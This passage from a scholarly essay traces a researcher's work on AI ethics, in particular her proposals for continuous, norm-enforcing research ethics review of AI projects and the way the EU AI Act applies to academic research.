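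The text changed between the SIENNA annex of February and the article of December. The December abstract names the ethics of care and other feminist approaches as sources, adds environmental damage to the risks of AI, and calls for more social science and humanities in AI development. The authors also became more careful about what care ethicists object to. In February they called it the "law conception of ethics", Anscombe's phrase, and in December the principled approach. This is an improvement because Gilligan and Anscombe were criticising different things. The referees may have prompted some of these changes, though others could already have been in the March version.

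In *Power and inequalities*, a single-authored chapter in the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*, Rességuier (2023) took the argument further. The subtitle, "lifting the veil of ignorance in AI ethics", reverses Rawls's image. Rességuier mainly argues that mainstream ethics systematically neglects power and inequality, and that this neglect helps explain why critics find AI ethics ineffective.

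Rességuier distinguishes ethics as soft law, which tries to limit the power that some people have over others, from ethics as a constantly renewed attention, which strengthens people's power to act. The second develops the 2021 idea of normative capacity, and its wording recalls Spinoza, whose ethics the earlier article had recommended.

More importantly, soft law now has a useful role, although Rességuier and Rodrigues had mostly warned against it in 2020. Rességuier wants institutions, such as those that review research, to put ethics into practice and make sure people comply. In the hospital example, a research ethics committee could hold up the project until the developers had checked the women's diagnoses, whereas a cardiologist on the design team could only have asked them to do so.

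## Research ethics for AI and the present role, 2022 to 2026

In her November 2023 talk at Palaiseau, near Paris, Rességuier explained how research ethics committees could enforce norms for AI. She did so again in *Research Ethics Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Resseguier, 2024), a short paper for ETHICOMP, a conference on the ethics of computing held in Spain in March 2024.

### Norms and reflection

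Both texts rely on the division of ethics into norms and reflection. Norms specify what researchers must do. Reflection, which corresponds to Canguilhem's normative capacity, lets researchers respond to new situations and change the norms.

In the slides for the talk, Rességuier blames the troubles of AI ethics on a confusion between the two, which results in weak norms that companies can easily manipulate and in superficial reflection. For example, a company might adopt the principle of transparency. The principle looks like a rule, but nobody checks whether the company follows it, so the company can decide for itself what counts as transparent. The principle is also the product of somebody's reflection, so the staff may feel that the ethical thinking is finished.

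The distinction helps explain why the 2020 article drew such different responses. Munn wanted penalties for companies that break their principles, while Segerdahl wanted people to think afresh. Under the later model, these are two separate needs of AI ethics.

Rességuier's remedy is to strengthen norms and reflection separately. She argues that norms need sanctions, such as the European Commission's power to withdraw funding from a Horizon Europe project that fails to meet its ethics requirements. Sanctions also make it possible to draw red lines against harms such as mass surveillance. Industry representatives had reportedly kept limits of this kind out of the Commission's 2019 guidelines.

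Reflection needs time and outside knowledge. Researchers might submit a statement of their project's likely effects on society, or discuss those effects with an expert at several stages. The slides cite Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which requires researchers to write such a statement before they receive certain grants.

The compulsory statement in the Stanford scheme is itself a norm, and a researcher who thinks a frank answer may lose them the grant has a reason to write a reassuring one. In *Proposals for adaptation of ethics review processes*, Aliukonis, Gefenas and Lukaševičienė (2024) describe a similar problem outside the EU, where it is "not uncommon" for researchers to shape a proposal to win a committee's approval even if this makes the proposal less ethical. Researchers may be more candid with an expert adviser who has no say over the funding. According to Aliukonis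 and colleagues, many EU-funded projects on new technologies already have an independent expert adviser.

### Three changes to ethics review

Research ethics committees grew out of medicine and still exist mainly to protect the people who take part in studies, a focus that suits AI research badly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in *Looking before we leap* (2022) that many AI projects escape review because they do not directly intervene in anyone's body or life. Projects that reuse public datasets are often exempt too.

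At Palaiseau, Rességuier asked for three changes to ethics review. It should continue throughout a project instead of happening once at the start. It should cover a system's effects on society once people are using it, as well as its effects on participants. It should also apply to companies as well as universities.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers would welcome continuous review. Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues surveyed 187 European experts in early 2024 for *Ethical Challenges of New Technologies and Insights from Research Ethics Experts* (2026). Over 70% said that the main check on research into AI in health was a single review before the project began. Only 41% rated the existing arrangements for such research as sufficient, against 69% for biobanks, which store human tissue samples. Continuous oversight of AI in health seemed feasible to 73%, but only about a fifth reported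 monitoring after approval as the usual practice, so most of those who thought it feasible were probably not speaking from experience.

Lukaševičienė and colleagues also warn that continuous review would create extra paperwork for committees, many of whose members are volunteers, and would require more funding and training. Expertise is also limited. In the same survey, 59% named poor scientific or technical understanding as an obstacle to reviewing AI in health, and about a fifth of those who answered a question on bias felt incompetent to assess it. Reviewing a project repeatedly is unlikely to help a committee that lacks the expertise to recognise a biased dataset.

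Extending review to industry is harder still. Aliukonis and colleagues note that a company in a hurry to sell its product may avoid review or set up its own committee. Another company may want a review and find no committee to do it. The sanction Rességuier recommends is also useless against a company that takes no public money. For most of industry, the norms would have to be required by law or by customers, which is where Rességuier and Rodrigues had left the argument in 2020.

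### An imagined project

Suppose a university and a software company win a three-year EU grant to predict which pupils will leave school early, using 40,000 old school records with the names removed. Because the partners recruit no participants and the records already exist, an ordinary ethics committee might review the project only once, to check its data protection.

A committee that followed Rességuier's model would begin with norms. It might require the team to document where the records came from and compare the software's error rates for different groups of pupils. The funder could stop payments if the team refused.

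The committee would also ask for a statement of the system's effects on society. The team writes that pupils at risk will get extra tutoring. A sociologist of education replies that the authorities judge schools by exam results, so a head teacher could use the same list to push weak pupils out before the exams. The committee then requires any school that uses the software to agree not to use the list to exclude pupils, a norm that nobody had thought of at the start.

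In the second year, the team tries the software in a school of 1,000 pupils. It flags 120 of them, but the school has tutoring places for only 50. The other 70 get only a label that their teachers can see. A review in the first month would probably have missed this, because nobody yet knew how many pupils the software would flag or how many places the school could offer. The committee adds another rule that the software may show a school only as many names as the school can help.

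The grant ends after the third year, and the company starts selling the software to schools in other countries. The committee now has no power over the company. The AI Act can class software used in education as high-risk, so a regulator might take over some of the supervision. But the regulator would check only the duties in the Act, which don't include the rule about tutoring places.

### The article with Fabienne Ufert and the AI Act

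Resseguier and Ufert (2024) argued in *AI research ethics is in its infancy*, published in the journal *Research Ethics*, that ethics review of AI lacks structure and criteria, so committees have no settled way to tell whether a project respects the principles that everyone endorses. They proposed the AI Act, then still a draft, as the source of the norms that committees would enforce.

The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposes heavy obligations on high-risk systems in areas such as employment and policing. Rességuier and Ufert examine what this risk-based approach implies for research ethics and identify some of the Act's obligations as especially valuable for ethics review.

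An ethics committee could borrow from the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to Wernick and Meding's *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), the provider of such a system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, document design choices and steps against bias, and deal with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties are far easier for a committee to check than "fairness". The duty to keep managing risks also fits Rességuier's demand for review throughout a project.

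However, a committee that sorted projects only by the categories borrowed from the Act might approve a project that causes a new kind of harm. Rességuier and Rodrigues had found the same weakness in AI principles. The two-part model can address this, since reflection is supposed to correct the norms, but only if the committee keeps time for reflection after the checking.

Resseguier and Ufert knew that the August 2023 draft of the Act did not apply its obligations to scientific research. They expected it to affect research strongly anyway, because researchers often have to plan for a product's sale or test it in real conditions. The Act as adopted supports this expectation. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world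 conditions. The school trial in the imagined project could therefore make the Act apply before the company had sold anything.

EU law can also disrupt research indirectly. *Features and functionality of the Iterapi platform for internet-based psychological treatments* reports that one trial of online therapy for depressed adolescents stopped after recruiting 35 of a planned 240 participants. This was mainly because EU rules against profiling minors for online advertising had blocked the researchers' usual way of recruiting participants.

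Wernick and Meding, who work on AI and law at the University of Tübingen, think the Act may bind many researchers directly. They point out that Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service but does not mention placing it on the market. Under the Act, making something available on the market includes supplying it for free. Machine learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models, usually on sites where anyone in the EU can download them. A researcher who does so may therefore become a "provider" with the same duties as a large company. Fines go up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for a banned practice.

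The argument is weakest on commerce. Under the Act, a supply counts as making available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity". Wernick and Meding argue that this phrase is broad enough to cover professional work. But under the EU's guidance on product rules, which they cite, the relevant factors include how regularly someone supplies goods and with what intentions, and a doctoral student who posts one model alongside a paper is doing something very different from running a business. They also cite a dictionary definition of research, "systematic investigation", to suggest that uploading a model is not research, but most scientists would say that publishing results is part of research. Wernick and Meding have shown that the law is uncertain, which is their main complaint, but not that a court would treat ordinary academic publication as commercial activity.

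Wernick and Meding's argument also counts against Resseguier and Ufert's proposal, though they do not discuss it. They fear the Act's duties because researchers lack the time, money and expertise to meet them, and researchers would be just as short of time if an ethics committee imposed the duties. Resseguier and Ufert have a partial defence, because they select only some of the Act's obligations, and a committee can ask less of a small project than of a large one. Losing a grant is also a milder threat than a fine in the millions.

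To reduce the legal risk, Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish only a model and not a complete system, to state that it is for research alone, and to make anyone who downloads it agree to this. If a researcher did all this, a committee following Rességuier's approach would still want to know who was likely to download the model and what they would do with it.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable phased in the provisions through 2027. A committee that adopted the Act's high-risk duties when the article came out would have applied them to research well before companies had to meet them for their products.

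### The projects behind the proposals

Rességuier developed these ideas while working on two EU projects, where others were reaching similar conclusions. TechEthos ran from January 2021 to the end of 2023 and dealt with climate engineering, neurotechnology and "digital extended reality", which covered virtual worlds and language software. Rességuier was a contributing author of the project's main ethical analysis, *Identification and specification of potential ethical issues and impacts* (Adomaitis, Grinbaum and Lenzi, 2022), and in 2023 reviewed drafts for the project, including *Evolution of advanced TechEthos scenarios* (Grinbaum, Adomaitis and colleagues, 2023).

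Another of those drafts, *Criteria for ethical review by RECs in emerging technology research* (Seedall, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023), recommended that researchers reflect on how their work affects society, that committees add further checks during high-risk projects, and that private companies have incentives to take part in ethics review. Rességuier read the draft in August 2023, three months before she asked for much the same changes in her Palaiseau talk.

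The other project, irecs, ran from October 2022 to September 2025 with a grant of €3.8 million. Rességuier contributed to *Recommendations to address ethical challenges from research in new technologies* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2023) and was one of its two reviewers. Aucouturier and Grinbaum call for ongoing evaluation in place of one-time compliance checks. They finished the report six days before the Palaiseau workshop opened. It is impossible to tell whether Rességuier took the idea of ongoing evaluation from the report or helped contribute it.

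The case for continuous review was therefore widely shared by late 2023. Rességuier stands out more for wanting committees both to help researchers reflect and to become stricter about compliance. By contrast, in the iRECS policy brief *Reviewing the Ethics of AI in health and healthcare* (2024), Aucouturier and Grinbaum advised committees to "move away from assessing compliance" and help researchers to reflect.

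### The present role

The latest dated record of Rességuier's employment appears to be the irecs report by Aliukonis and colleagues, which the project delivered on 17 October 2024. It lists Rességuier as a contributor from Trilateral Research but gives no job title. The ETHICOMP paper of March 2024 lists the affiliation in Ireland. Whether Rességuier still works for the company in late 2026 is unknown.

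Rességuier's publications also seem to stop in 2024. She did not co-author the 2026 article by Lukaševičienė and six colleagues on the survey of ethics experts, although its introduction quotes the article she wrote with Ufert. Neither the Palaiseau slides nor the ETHICOMP paper mentions catastrophic risk or AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.
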